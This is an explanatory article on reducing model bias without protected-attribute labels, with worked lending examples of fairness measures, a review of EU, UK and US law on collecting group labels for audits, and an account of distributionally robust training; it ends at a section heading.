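# Debiasing without protected-attribute labels, and the trade-off between privacy and auditing for discrimination

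## What debiasing without group labels means

Organisations use machine-learning models to make or inform decisions about who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a treatment programme. A model can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about one group than another. Debiasing means changing the data, the training or the outputs to reduce such a disparity. Most debiasing methods require data on who belongs to which group, which organisations often lack because they never asked, people declined to answer, or the law restricts the question. Attribute-agnostic debiasing means trying to reduce a model's bias without using that data in training.

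One source of the bias is standard training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation. It picks the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where loss measures how wrong each prediction is. Every example counts equally in that average, so a small group has little effect on it. If a group makes up 5% of the data and the model's error rate on it rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises by only two percentage points. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that after standard training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a hair-colour classifier was right 95.0% of the time on average but 57.6% of the time on the combination of hair colour and sex that it handled worst.

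### Attributes, labels and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination. The exact list depends on the statute, as the Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* notes for the United States. A group label records one person's value of a protected attribute, such as the entry "female" in a customer file. A proxy is a variable that carries information about the attribute without stating it. Postcodes are the standard example, because people of the same origins tend to live in the same neighbourhoods (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024, *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*).

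Take a lender that serves two postcodes. Of group A, 80% live in postcode 1 and 20% in postcode 2. Of group B, 20% live in postcode 1 and 80% in postcode 2. The lender never sees anyone's group. It approves 70% of applicants in postcode 1 and 40% in postcode 2, and within each postcode it treats the two groups alike. The approval rates by group are then

- A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%
- B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

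This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it. If the lender cannot justify the rule that puts B at a disadvantage, lawyers call the result disparate impact.

### Three measures of disparity

Approval rates leave out whether the approvals were right, so the example needs one more layer. Suppose that 60% of applicants in each postcode, from either group, would repay. In postcode 1 the lender approves everyone who would repay and a quarter of those who would default. In postcode 2 it approves only half of those who would repay, and again a quarter of those who would default. (These figures reproduce the 70% and 40% above.) For 100 applicants from each group the results are:

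| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all 100 | 64 | 46 |
| Approved, of the 60 who would repay | 54 (90%) | 36 (60%) |
| Approved, of the 40 who would default | 10 (25%) | 10 (25%) |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 66 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share who receive the favourable decision. Here it is 64 − 46 = 18 percentage points.

The equalized odds gap is the larger of two between-group differences, one in the true-positive rate and one in the false-positive rate. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, also computes it this way. The true-positive rate, the share of people with the good outcome whom the lender approves, is 90% for A and 60% for B. The false-positive rate, the share of people with the bad outcome whom the lender approves, is 25% for both, so the gap is 30 percentage points.

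Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group for which the model is least accurate, here 66%. Overall accuracy is 75%, and it would rise to 82% if there were nine A applicants for every B applicant, even though B's accuracy would still be 66%. Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so it shows little about disparities between groups, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) observes. Much of the research defines groups by combining the attribute with the outcome, as in the CelebA figure above. Under that definition, the worst group in the lending example is B applicants who would repay, with an accuracy of 60%.

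The measures can disagree about the same system. COMPAS is a risk score that judges in Broward County, Florida, use when setting bail, and Stanford MSE 125 tabulates its results for 5,278 defendants. It rated 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of White defendants as medium or high risk, a demographic parity gap of 24.5 points. For Black and White defendants respectively, the shares were 42.3% and 22.0% among those who did not reoffend within two years, and 71.5% and 50.4% among those who did, so the equalized odds gap is 21 points. Yet the same figures imply an accuracy of about 65% for Black defendants and 67% for White defendants, so someone who checked only worst-group accuracy would see little sign of a problem.

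A developer also can't simply reduce every gap to zero. Suppose both groups have true-positive rate *t* and false-positive rate *f*, so the equalized odds gap is zero. A group in which a share *p* would repay then has an approval rate of *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*). Two groups with different values of *p* can have the same approval rate only if *t* = *f*. The lender would then approve good and bad risks at the same rate, making its predictions useless. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove a general version in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness. The chapter also shows that groups can be treated unequally even when a gap is zero. A company that selects carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at equal rates, has no demographic parity gap, but the carelessly chosen group is likely to look worse later.

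A fairness audit examines a system's outcomes or errors by group, and either the system's owner or an outsider can carry it out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice, in which the auditor selects a measure, computes it on a test set and compares the result with a fixed threshold. One example is the four-fifths rule from US employment regulation, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If we apply this rule to the lender, the lower rate is 72% of the higher one (46/64), so the lender fails. Ferrara objects that a single number does not show sampling noise. With 100 applicants from each group, the lender's 18-point gap has a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points. With 25 from each, the margin is about 27 points, and the auditor could not tell the gap from zero.

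### Deleting the attribute and correcting the bias

Removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs, a common first idea that researchers call fairness through unawareness, can leave a disparity in its outputs. The lender in the example already excludes the attribute, and B's approval rate is still 18 points below A's.

How much deleting the group label achieves depends on what else is in the data. Stanford MSE 125 simulated 5,000 people with a group, a repayment ability and a proxy that depended on both, much as a postcode might. A model given all three variables predicted average repayment probabilities 10.5 percentage points apart for the two groups. A model given only the proxy predicted averages 14.7 points apart. The course text attributes the wider gap to the model's heavier reliance on the proxy, but the second model had also lost the repayment-ability variable, so the comparison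 doesn't isolate the effect of removing the group. A rough calculation from the simulation's equations suggests that removing only the group would shrink the gap from 10.5 points to about 4.

Removing the attribute achieves even less when the data are richer. A visit to one website may be only faintly correlated with sex, but a whole browsing history contains hundreds of such signals, which together can identify sex fairly well. *Classification* calls this a redundant encoding: a model trained without the attribute reconstructs it from the remaining variables and ends up practically the same. The chapter adds that removing the attribute can also do harm. Some medication decisions legitimately depend on race where race correlates with an underlying cause, and making those decisions independent of race can hurt the patient.

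Attribute-agnostic debiasing also works without group labels, but it aims to change the model's behaviour. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, distinguish it from unawareness by intention. Unawareness deliberately omits the missing information and defines fairness as that omission, whereas methods for incomplete demographics treat the missing information as an obstacle. The lending example shows how such a method might overcome it. The lender's decisions are wrong for 10% of applicants in postcode 1 and 40% in postcode 2. If the lender could learn how refused applicants would have behaved, it could see this cluster of errors without knowing which group lives there. This is a large assumption, because refused applicants have no loan to repay. If the lender then gathered better evidence on postcode 2 and came to approve every applicant there who would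 repay, both groups would have an approval rate of 70% and an accuracy of 90%. The demographic parity and equalized odds gaps would both be zero, without the lender having recorded anyone's group.

This works because the errors happen to be concentrated among members of group B. If they had been concentrated among the self-employed instead, and both groups had contained equally many self-employed people, the same repair would have raised accuracy without changing any gap between A and B. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023) raises this doubt about classifiers that work without demographic data, noting that it is unclear which groups they help because no one specifies which groups matter.

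### The four points at which labels enter

A debiasing method described as needing "no group labels" usually avoids them only in training. Labels can enter the work at four points, and a developer who lacks them has to check whether the method needs them at each one.

Some debiasing methods use group labels directly in training. Group DRO, a well-known example, minimises the highest loss among the labelled groups instead of the average loss. Attribute-agnostic methods train the model without group labels.

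In tuning, the developer chooses the method's settings, such as how heavily to weight misclassified examples or when to stop training. Developers usually train several candidates and compare them on a validation set, which is data held back from training. Picking the candidate with the best worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation set. Gourabathina and colleagues note that Just Train Twice and Automatic Feature Reweighting, two popular methods described as group-agnostic, rely on labels at this point. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) presents another method that assumes no group labels at training time but uses some in tuning. The researchers take a group-labelled sample of the validation data, between 3% and 15% depending on the dataset. They use one part to tune a model that predicts the attribute and the other to tune the debiasing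 method. A lender with no group labels could not tune the method this way.

Some methods need each new person's group label at prediction time. Fairlearn's threshold optimiser, for example, keeps the trained model unchanged and sets a separate cut-off score for each group, so it requires the protected attribute at deployment. A bank with group labels for all its past customers would still be unable to use the tool on an applicant who left the question blank. Even with the labels, the bank would be openly applying different cut-offs to different groups, which is a common objection to the technique.

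The measures defined above all compare groups, and almost all research on attribute-agnostic methods relies on group labels to compute them during evaluation. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, trained classifiers of facial features without using the "male" and "young" labels in their datasets, then used those labels to measure the remaining bias. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) assumes that the attribute is observed in the test set so that the researchers can report the true fairness violation. Even *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025), which describes a setting with attribute information "entirely unavailable" as more realistic and challenging, specifies only that the information is unavailable for training, model selection and tuning, and does not mention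 evaluation.

### Why evaluation is the hard case

A developer who lacks group labels during training can instead use the model's errors, or another signal that happens to correlate with group membership, to debias the model. The developer still needs group labels at evaluation to check whether the debiasing worked.

The lender knows that it approves 70% of applicants in postcode 1 and 40% in postcode 2. If it approves groups A and B at the same rate within each postcode, the demographic parity gap is 30 points multiplied by the difference between the share of A and the share of B who live in postcode 1. With shares of 80% and 20%, the gap is 18 points. With 55% and 45% it is 3 points, and with equal shares it is zero. The lender's records are the same in all three cases. Outside statistics on where each group lives would narrow the range of possible gaps, but they would not show whether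 the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each postcode.

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), an early and influential attempt to train for unknown groups, states that such methods are difficult to evaluate in a real application without demographic data. Benchmarks avoid this problem by using datasets that have group labels and withholding the labels during training. Success on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, is a reason to try a method, but it doesn't show that the method will work for the lender's applicants, and the lender has no group labels to check whether it did.

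Sometimes a benchmark's labels are guesses. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their method on posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They withheld attributes such as gender from the method and used them to score it. Stack Exchange had no gender records, so they inferred gender by matching users' display names against official lists of baby names in England and Wales. The gender gap they report is therefore between users with typically male names and users with typically female names, and users whose names suggest the wrong gender are counted in the wrong group.

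## Whether group labels may be collected

An organisation that wants to check how a model treats different groups must find out whether it can lawfully obtain the group labels. The law differs by country, industry and attribute. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) compared lending, employment and health care in the United States and found that some companies must collect data on race and sex, others are mostly barred from collecting it, and others can choose.

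### Why the labels are missing

Legal limits explain only some of the gaps. Many American health insurers believed that collecting data on race and ethnicity was illegal, until legal analysis showed that civil rights law allowed it. Health care providers may ask patients for this data, but they have struggled to persuade most patients to answer. Bogen and colleagues suggest that patients distrust the institutions and fear that their answers could be used against them.

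Refusals to give a group label also distort the results if they depend on the lender's decision. Suppose the lender from the earlier example asks for group labels after announcing its decisions. Only two in five of the rejected group B applicants answer, compared with four in five of all other applicants. Among those who answer, the approval rates are 64% for group A and 63% for group B, although the true gap is 18 points.

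Collecting group labels costs money, and a measured disparity can become evidence against the company that measured it. When the Federal Reserve proposed in 1995 to let lenders record the race and sex of applicants for non-mortgage loans, lenders objected to the cost and warned that asking could deter some minority applicants. Health plans have admitted hesitating to collect such data for fear of accusations of discrimination. Bogen and colleagues conclude that banks and employers are unlikely to volunteer to collect data that could expose them to new claims, and might even resist reforms that made collection easier.

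Technology companies often have no clear legal guidance on collecting group labels, so the easiest course is not to collect them. Some hold the information anyway. LinkedIn, for example, was already inferring jobseekers' gender for advertising when it began using gender to balance recruiters' search results.

### Which labels EU law protects specially

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Disability usually counts as health data, according to *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* by the European Disability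 Forum (EDF), which campaigns for disability rights.

Sex and age are not among the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR. A European lender still needs a lawful ground and a specific purpose for holding them, but it doesn't need an Article 9 exception. It can therefore often audit its decisions by sex and age even when it can't audit them by ethnicity or religion.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner could fall under Article 9, because readers could infer the person's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, an ethnicity label that a company guesses from a surname is special-category data too, so guessing the label does not exempt the company from Article 9.

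Two of the exceptions matter most for a fairness audit. The first is explicit consent, which suits a voluntary survey. But consent must be freely given, and a borrower or job applicant may suspect that refusing will harm the application. The second covers processing that serves a substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law. A company cannot invoke it merely because it considers its own audit worthwhile; it needs a law that provides for the processing. The EU has now passed a broad law of this kind for bias testing.

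### What Article 4a of the AI Act permits

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, distinguishes providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a bank loan. The Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to find and correct bias.

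An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it. The European Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, records. The official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, limits the permission to what is "strictly necessary" and attaches six conditions to it, on top of the GDPR's ordinary rules:

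- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not let the organisation detect and correct the bias effectively.
- (b) The organisation sets technical limits on re-use and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- (c) Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
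- (d) The organisation does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties, or let them access it in any other way.
- (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) The organisation's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

Under condition (a), a developer who uses attribute-agnostic debiasing will find it hard to argue that training requires ethnicity labels, since the method is designed to correct bias with other data. The argument for using the labels in evaluation is much stronger, because the lender in the earlier example could not measure its gap without them.

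Synthetic data can seldom replace real group labels. It consists of artificial records, often generated to preserve the patterns in real ones. If the lender never recorded ethnicity, synthetic records based on its files will not contain it either. If the files do contain ethnicity, the synthetic version may reproduce their biases and omissions, EDF warns. A developer could give reasons like these in the records that condition (f) requires.

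Article 4a now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. These newly covered groups may use special categories of personal data only to look for bias that is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and they must meet all six conditions. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justifies the extension on the grounds that deployers can also cause bias and that systems outside the high-risk class can do serious harm. Its example is a scoring tool for public permits or licences, which could exclude some groups from public services.

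A bank may buy a credit-scoring system that the vendor tested on people quite unlike the bank's applicants. The original Act allowed the vendor to use ethnicity data to look for bias, but the bank, as a deployer, could not rely on the same permission. Now the bank can also use such data to examine its own decisions.

The paragraph that extends the permission to hold group labels says that it "does not create any obligation" to detect and correct bias. The AI Act places that duty on providers of high-risk systems, but the omnibus has postponed it. According to EDF, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment and lending, and from August 2028 to AI inside products such as medical devices. European Union legislators intended the permission to apply earlier so that providers could prepare, and it is already in force. For now, a provider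 may hold ethnicity labels to test a lending model, but the Act does not yet require it to run the test.

The permission removes the need for consent to process group labels, but an applicant can still leave the question about group membership blank, so labels may still be missing.

A separate Commission proposal, which EDF calls the Data Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. EDF still described it as a proposal in June 2026, after the European Parliament had approved the AI omnibus. The Commission's draft would add an Article 9 exception for special-category data that remain in AI training data despite efforts to keep them out. The exception would be of little help to auditors, who need to collect labels on purpose. The final text could differ from the draft, so an organisation planning an audit should check whether the proposal has become law.

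### Outside audits and repeat audits

Conditions (d) and (e) protect the people whose data an organisation holds, but they also make it harder for anyone else to check the organisation's results and for the organisation to repeat its own check.

Read literally, condition (d) bars an independent auditor from seeing the labels, because an auditor is another party. A looser reading is possible because the GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes processors, which are firms that handle data on an organisation's instructions. If "other parties" in Article 4a has the same meaning, a lender could engage an audit firm as its processor and give it access. But the AI Act uses a different term and does not define it, and an auditor who handles the data on the lender's instructions is less independent. A researcher or campaign group that the lender had not engaged would have no access under either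 reading.

The parties can avoid part of the problem by having the lender run the auditor's code on its own data and share only the totals. The auditor could use each group's numbers of applicants and approvals to recalculate the gap in approval rates and its margin of error. It could not tell whether the lender had put applicants in the right groups or left some of them out. Totals for very small groups can also reveal individuals, so the lender would have to withhold or combine them.

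Public authorities are in a better position, because the AI Act separately entitles market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. Equality bodies could previously ask providers and deployers directly for documents about a high-risk system, but the omnibus makes them send such requests through the market surveillance authority. EDF fears that those authorities, which have expertise in products rather than discrimination, will delay or filter the requests. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

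Condition (d) also affects systems that several companies build between them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. The company that builds the recruitment system must make sure the system complies, but may struggle to get technical information about the model. If that company finds a gap between ethnic groups, condition (d) appears to prevent it from sending the labelled records to the model's developer to trace the cause.

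Condition (e) creates a problem of timing. A model that treats groups alike this year may not do so next year, because the developer has retrained it or because different people are applying. On a strict reading, the lender must delete its labels as soon as it has corrected the bias it found, and each later audit needs new labels and a new justification. A looser reading is that correction continues for as long as the system is in use, so the lender could set a retention period long enough for a planned series of audits. The words "whichever comes first" favour the strict reading, and a cautious organisation would plan for it. (If an audit finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, and the retention period and the test of strict necessity decide when the labels must go.)

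Before deleting the group labels, the lender should therefore count approvals, refusals, repayments and defaults by group for each version of the model, and let any outside auditor run its own code. It can keep the totals if they don't identify anyone. After the labels are deleted, it can't make new comparisons between groups for the same people. For example, if it runs a retrained model on last year's applicants, it will get new decisions but won't be able to sort them by group.

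None of this applies to sex and age, because Article 4a governs only special categories of data. An organisation can keep sex and age labels between audits, subject to the GDPR's ordinary storage limits.

Britain is outside the AI Act and has a simpler rule. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation to monitor whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. Organisations may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and they must stop using a person's data if that person tells them to in writing. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, refers organisations to this provision for testing systems for discrimination. Unlike the AI Act, the provision doesn't require organisations to delete the data once the bias is corrected, so it fits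 repeated audits better.

### Asking credit applicants in the United States

American credit law reaches almost the opposite result for sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of a federal manual for bank examiners, sets out the limits. A lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless another rule requires the information. A form may offer optional titles such as Ms or Mr. Lenders can hold data on age more easily, because they may use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as it does not count against elderly applicants. An American car lender can therefore audit by age but generally has no record of sex, which a European lender may have on file.

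The ban was meant to protect applicants, because regulators in the 1970s feared that recording an applicant's race would make it easier to discriminate. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the regulation, considered relaxing the ban in 1995 and again from 1998. Supporters of the change pointed out that mortgage lenders had been recording race without the harm the Federal Reserve predicted. According to Bogen and colleagues, the Federal Reserve still expected that harm, and added that voluntary collection would produce incomplete and inconsistent data. Its 2003 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, kept the ban for non-mortgage credit but created an exception for self-tests.

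In a self-test, a lender collects data such as applicants' race and sex to find out whether it is discriminating, and it must tell applicants so. If an applicant declines to answer, the lender may judge race and sex from appearance and surname. If the test suggests a violation, the lender must try to identify its cause and extent. In return, government agencies usually cannot obtain the results for their investigations. This eases lenders' fear of creating evidence against themselves, but outsiders may never learn what the test found.

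Mortgages are the main exception to the ban. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to ask for each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, and to report them with income, loan details and the reasons for any refusal. Applicants need not answer. If an applicant doesn't, the lender notes this information as far as it can from visual observation or surname, under the monitoring rules of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011. Some labels in the mortgage data are therefore lenders' guesses.

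Community groups campaigned with the data for 1991, and the data for 1992 showed a significant rise in lending to minority and lower-income areas. Bogen and colleagues are cautious about attributing the rise to the data, which may have recorded a change that had already begun.

Without group labels, it can be hard to identify who should be compensated for discrimination. In 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice found that Ally Financial, a car lender, had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers, and an $80 million settlement followed. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the CFPB had to estimate it from surnames and addresses to decide whom to pay. Some White borrowers received cheques by mistake, and the same method could have missed people whom Ally had overcharged.

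Employment law, by contrast, has long required some employers to collect group labels. In 2020, Bogen and colleagues described a requirement that private employers with 100 or more staff report the race and sex of their workforce each year. Employers may use such data to examine the outcomes of their selection procedures, but not to select candidates. Bogen and colleagues also described a requirement that federal contractors ask job applicants for this information, under a 1965 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

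### The 2026 rule and the incentive to measure

A lender that may not ask about race still has a reason to estimate racial disparities if it can be liable for them. Until 2026, lenders could be liable for disparate impact under Regulation B, which treated a lending rule as justified only if it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful rule could serve as well.

The CFPB's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on 22 April 2026, removed disparate impact from the regulation with effect from 21 July. Lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this includes deliberately using a proxy. On the CFPB's reading of the Act, the postcode rule in the earlier example is unlawful only if the lender designed or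 applied it intending to favour or disadvantage a group.

Before the rule changed, the bureau had already closed the parts of its examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, according to its statement quoted in the law firm Hinshaw's analysis, *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*.

The legal dispute is about the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this wording does not refer to effects, and that regulators in the 1970s wrongly relied on committee reports to interpret it as covering them. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact under an employment statute with similar language. They add that, under the Act, courts consider whether a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which would be pointless if every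 violation had to be intentional. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question for credit. One federal appeals court has held that the Act covers disparate impact, and others have assumed so without deciding.

The rule did not touch the limits on asking, as NCLC notes. The position since July 2026 therefore depends heavily on the type of loan:

| | Labels for race, ethnicity and sex | Grounds for a disparate-impact claim |
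|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Lender must ask; applicant may decline | Fair Housing Act; some state laws |
| Car loans, credit cards, personal loans | Lender may not ask, except in a self-test | Some state laws; the federal credit Act only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

The rule changes less for mortgages, where lenders hold labels and the Fair Housing Act still recognises disparate impact. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court's 2015 decision recognising such claims rests on the statute. For other consumer loans, lenders already lacked labels, and the rule removes the federal regulator's pressure to infer them. A companion rule, which KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* summarises, also narrows the data that lenders will have to collect on small-business loans.

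State law now matters more as a result. Nearly every state has some law against credit discrimination, though not all of these laws clearly cover unintended effects. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong credit discrimination statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

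Predictions about what lenders will do vary. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a note for creditors on the rule, likewise advises them not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, but a trade association for credit unions welcomed the greater flexibility. Some lenders may measure more if fear of creating evidence was what held them back, though this seems unlikely to be common. They still have reason for that fear wherever state law applies, and elsewhere they have less reason to pay for an analysis whose findings nobody can make them act on.

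The rule may even have narrowed the self-test exception. Regulation B defines a self-test as a check on compliance with the Act or the regulation. If neither covers unintended effects, a lender that collects race data solely to measure those effects may no longer be conducting a self-test. The lender could argue that a gap between groups is also a first sign of intentional discrimination, and one industry commenter accepted that such evidence can have value in cases of intentional discrimination. A lender would want legal advice before relying on this argument.

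The CFPB is also concerned that liability for disparate impact leads lenders to take race or sex into account when they design their policies. Opponents replied that the bureau had given no example of this, but a developer who trains several models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap is taking race into account. Attribute-agnostic methods avoid this during training, but the problem returns if the developer then uses group labels for tuning.

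Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports this suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for NCLC, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. If either suit succeeds, disparate impact could return to Regulation B, but lenders still could not ask most borrowers about race.

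### The arguments for collecting and for withholding labels

Supporters of collecting group labels argue that organisations need them to detect discrimination. Bogen and colleagues write, "Organizations cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see." They quote a 2003 analysis of health care, according to which having data does not guarantee action against a disparity, but lacking data practically guarantees inaction. On this view, declining to collect labels protects no one from discrimination and only makes it harder to prove.

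Automated decisions strengthen the argument. Opponents of the CFPB's rule said that intent is hard to prove and that liability for effects is especially important for AI-driven credit models. A plaintiff may find no email or remark explaining why such a model refuses one group more often, and must then rely on comparing outcomes. European Union legislators gave a related reason for Article 4a, calling bias detection a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination.

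The evidence that collecting group labels leads to fairer outcomes is weaker than the argument for collecting them. Lending to minority areas rose after the mortgage data became available, job segregation has declined since the 1960s, and health disparities have narrowed since insurers and hospitals began collecting more data. Bogen and colleagues say their case studies do not show that the data caused any of these changes.

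EDF argues against Article 4a on behalf of people the article is supposed to help. It wants developers to find and correct bias against persons with disabilities, but it objects that the EU widened the permission to use sensitive data without widening the duty to test. An employer or public authority can therefore decide that it may have a bias problem and process health data without consent. The safeguards depend largely on that same organisation, and EDF argues that a ban on re-using the data means little if no one checks whether organisations obey it.

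The data needed from disabled people can be unusually intimate. A sign language system may need recordings of a person's face, movements and signing style, and speech recognition may need the voices of people with atypical speech. EDF objects that companies could use this data to improve commercial products without giving the people who supplied it control or payment. "Without strict limits, this risks turning inclusion into extraction," it writes. European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions have warned that the approach could normalise large-scale collection of sensitive data. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked legislators to exclude children's data from Article 4a altogether.

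The EU's data protection authorities took a position between these two. In a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepted that organisations might need sensitive data to correct bias. They asked legislators to limit the wider permission to clearly defined cases in which bias could do serious harm, and to keep the test of strict necessity, which the Commission's draft had relaxed. The final text restores that test, but it covers a broader range of cases than they wanted. It applies to any AI system whose bias is likely to harm fundamental rights, and organisations judge for themselves whether their systems qualify.

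Both sides want less discrimination, but they disagree about whether an organisation that holds the labels will use them only for that purpose. EDF's objection is therefore strongest where an organisation has no duty to test and publishes nothing, and much weaker where the law requires an audit and publication of the results, as New York City's Local Law 144 does for automated hiring tools. Article 4a does little to settle the disagreement, because condition (d) denies the data to outsiders who could check whether an organisation had met the other five conditions.

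Bogen and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party collect and hold the labels and give the company only the findings. In the EU, a company that already held ethnicity data under Article 4a could not pass them to that third party. The third party would have to ask people itself and would need its own legal basis for doing so.

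## Training for the worst-off group without knowing who is in it

Group DRO minimises the highest loss among labelled groups, so an American car lender that is not allowed to ask borrowers about race cannot use it. The lender can instead train its model so that no sufficiently large set of borrowers has a high average loss. This covers any racial group that large, even though the lender never learns who belongs to it.

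Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues developed this approach in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) for services such as speech recognition, which makes more errors on minority accents. They took the aim from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. They assume that the population consists of several groups, but the developer does not know how many, how large they are or who belongs to them. The developer supplies only a lower limit on the smallest group's share of the population.

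### A ceiling on every group's loss

Standard training minimises the average loss over the population. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) considers many reweighted versions of the population, in which some people count for more and others for less, and minimises the average loss in the version where it is highest. One possible reweighting counts only the members of a particular group. If DRO considers that reweighting, the group's average loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. The developer can therefore lower an upper bound on the group's loss without identifying its members.

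Hashimoto and colleagues limit how far a reweighting may depart from the real population. Without a limit, the method would be useless, because the worst reweighting would put all the weight on the single worst prediction. Each person has a weight *w*, where 1 is normal and the average across the population is 1. The chi-squared divergence of a reweighting is the average of (*w* − 1)². The chi-squared ball of radius *r* contains every reweighting whose divergence is at most *r*, and training aims to minimize the worst-case loss over that ball.

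The ball has to be large enough to contain each group. For a group with population share α, *w* lies between 0 and 1/α, so *w*² is never more than *w*/α. The group's distance from the whole population is therefore

- average of (*w* − 1)² = (average of *w*²) − 1
- ≤ (average of *w*)/α − 1 = 1/α − 1

If no one outside the group has the same data as a member, the distance is exactly 1/α − 1, so any smaller radius would exclude the group's distribution.

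Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/α − 1)², because their proof replaces every (*w* − 1)² with that value. For small groups this is much larger than necessary. At α = 0.1 it is 81, when 9 would do. The ceiling still holds, but a ball of radius 81 contains every set that makes up at least 1/82 of the population. A lender that wanted to protect groups of 10% or more would be training for the worst 1.2% of its borrowers, and a set that small may consist mostly of odd cases and recording errors. (For a group that makes up more than half the population, the paper's radius is too small, but this causes no trouble if the developer sets the radius by the smallest group.)

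In training, the method ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and weights the others by how far their loss exceeds it. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the effect with two groups, one at −1 and one at 1, and a model that must give everyone the same number. Each person's loss is their distance from that number. If the second group makes up 10% of the population, standard training returns about −1, which suits the majority, while DRO returns a number close to 0, halfway between the groups.

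The ceiling is close to the group's true loss when its members all have similar losses. It is uninformative when the loss only counts errors. The lender in the earlier example misjudges 25% of its applicants, so the quarter with the highest losses is made up entirely of misjudged applicants. For any group that makes up a quarter of applicants or less, the ceiling on the error rate is therefore 100%. Developers usually train on a graded loss, which also depends on the model's confidence, but a few very high losses can loosen the ceiling there too.

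### When a badly served group leaves

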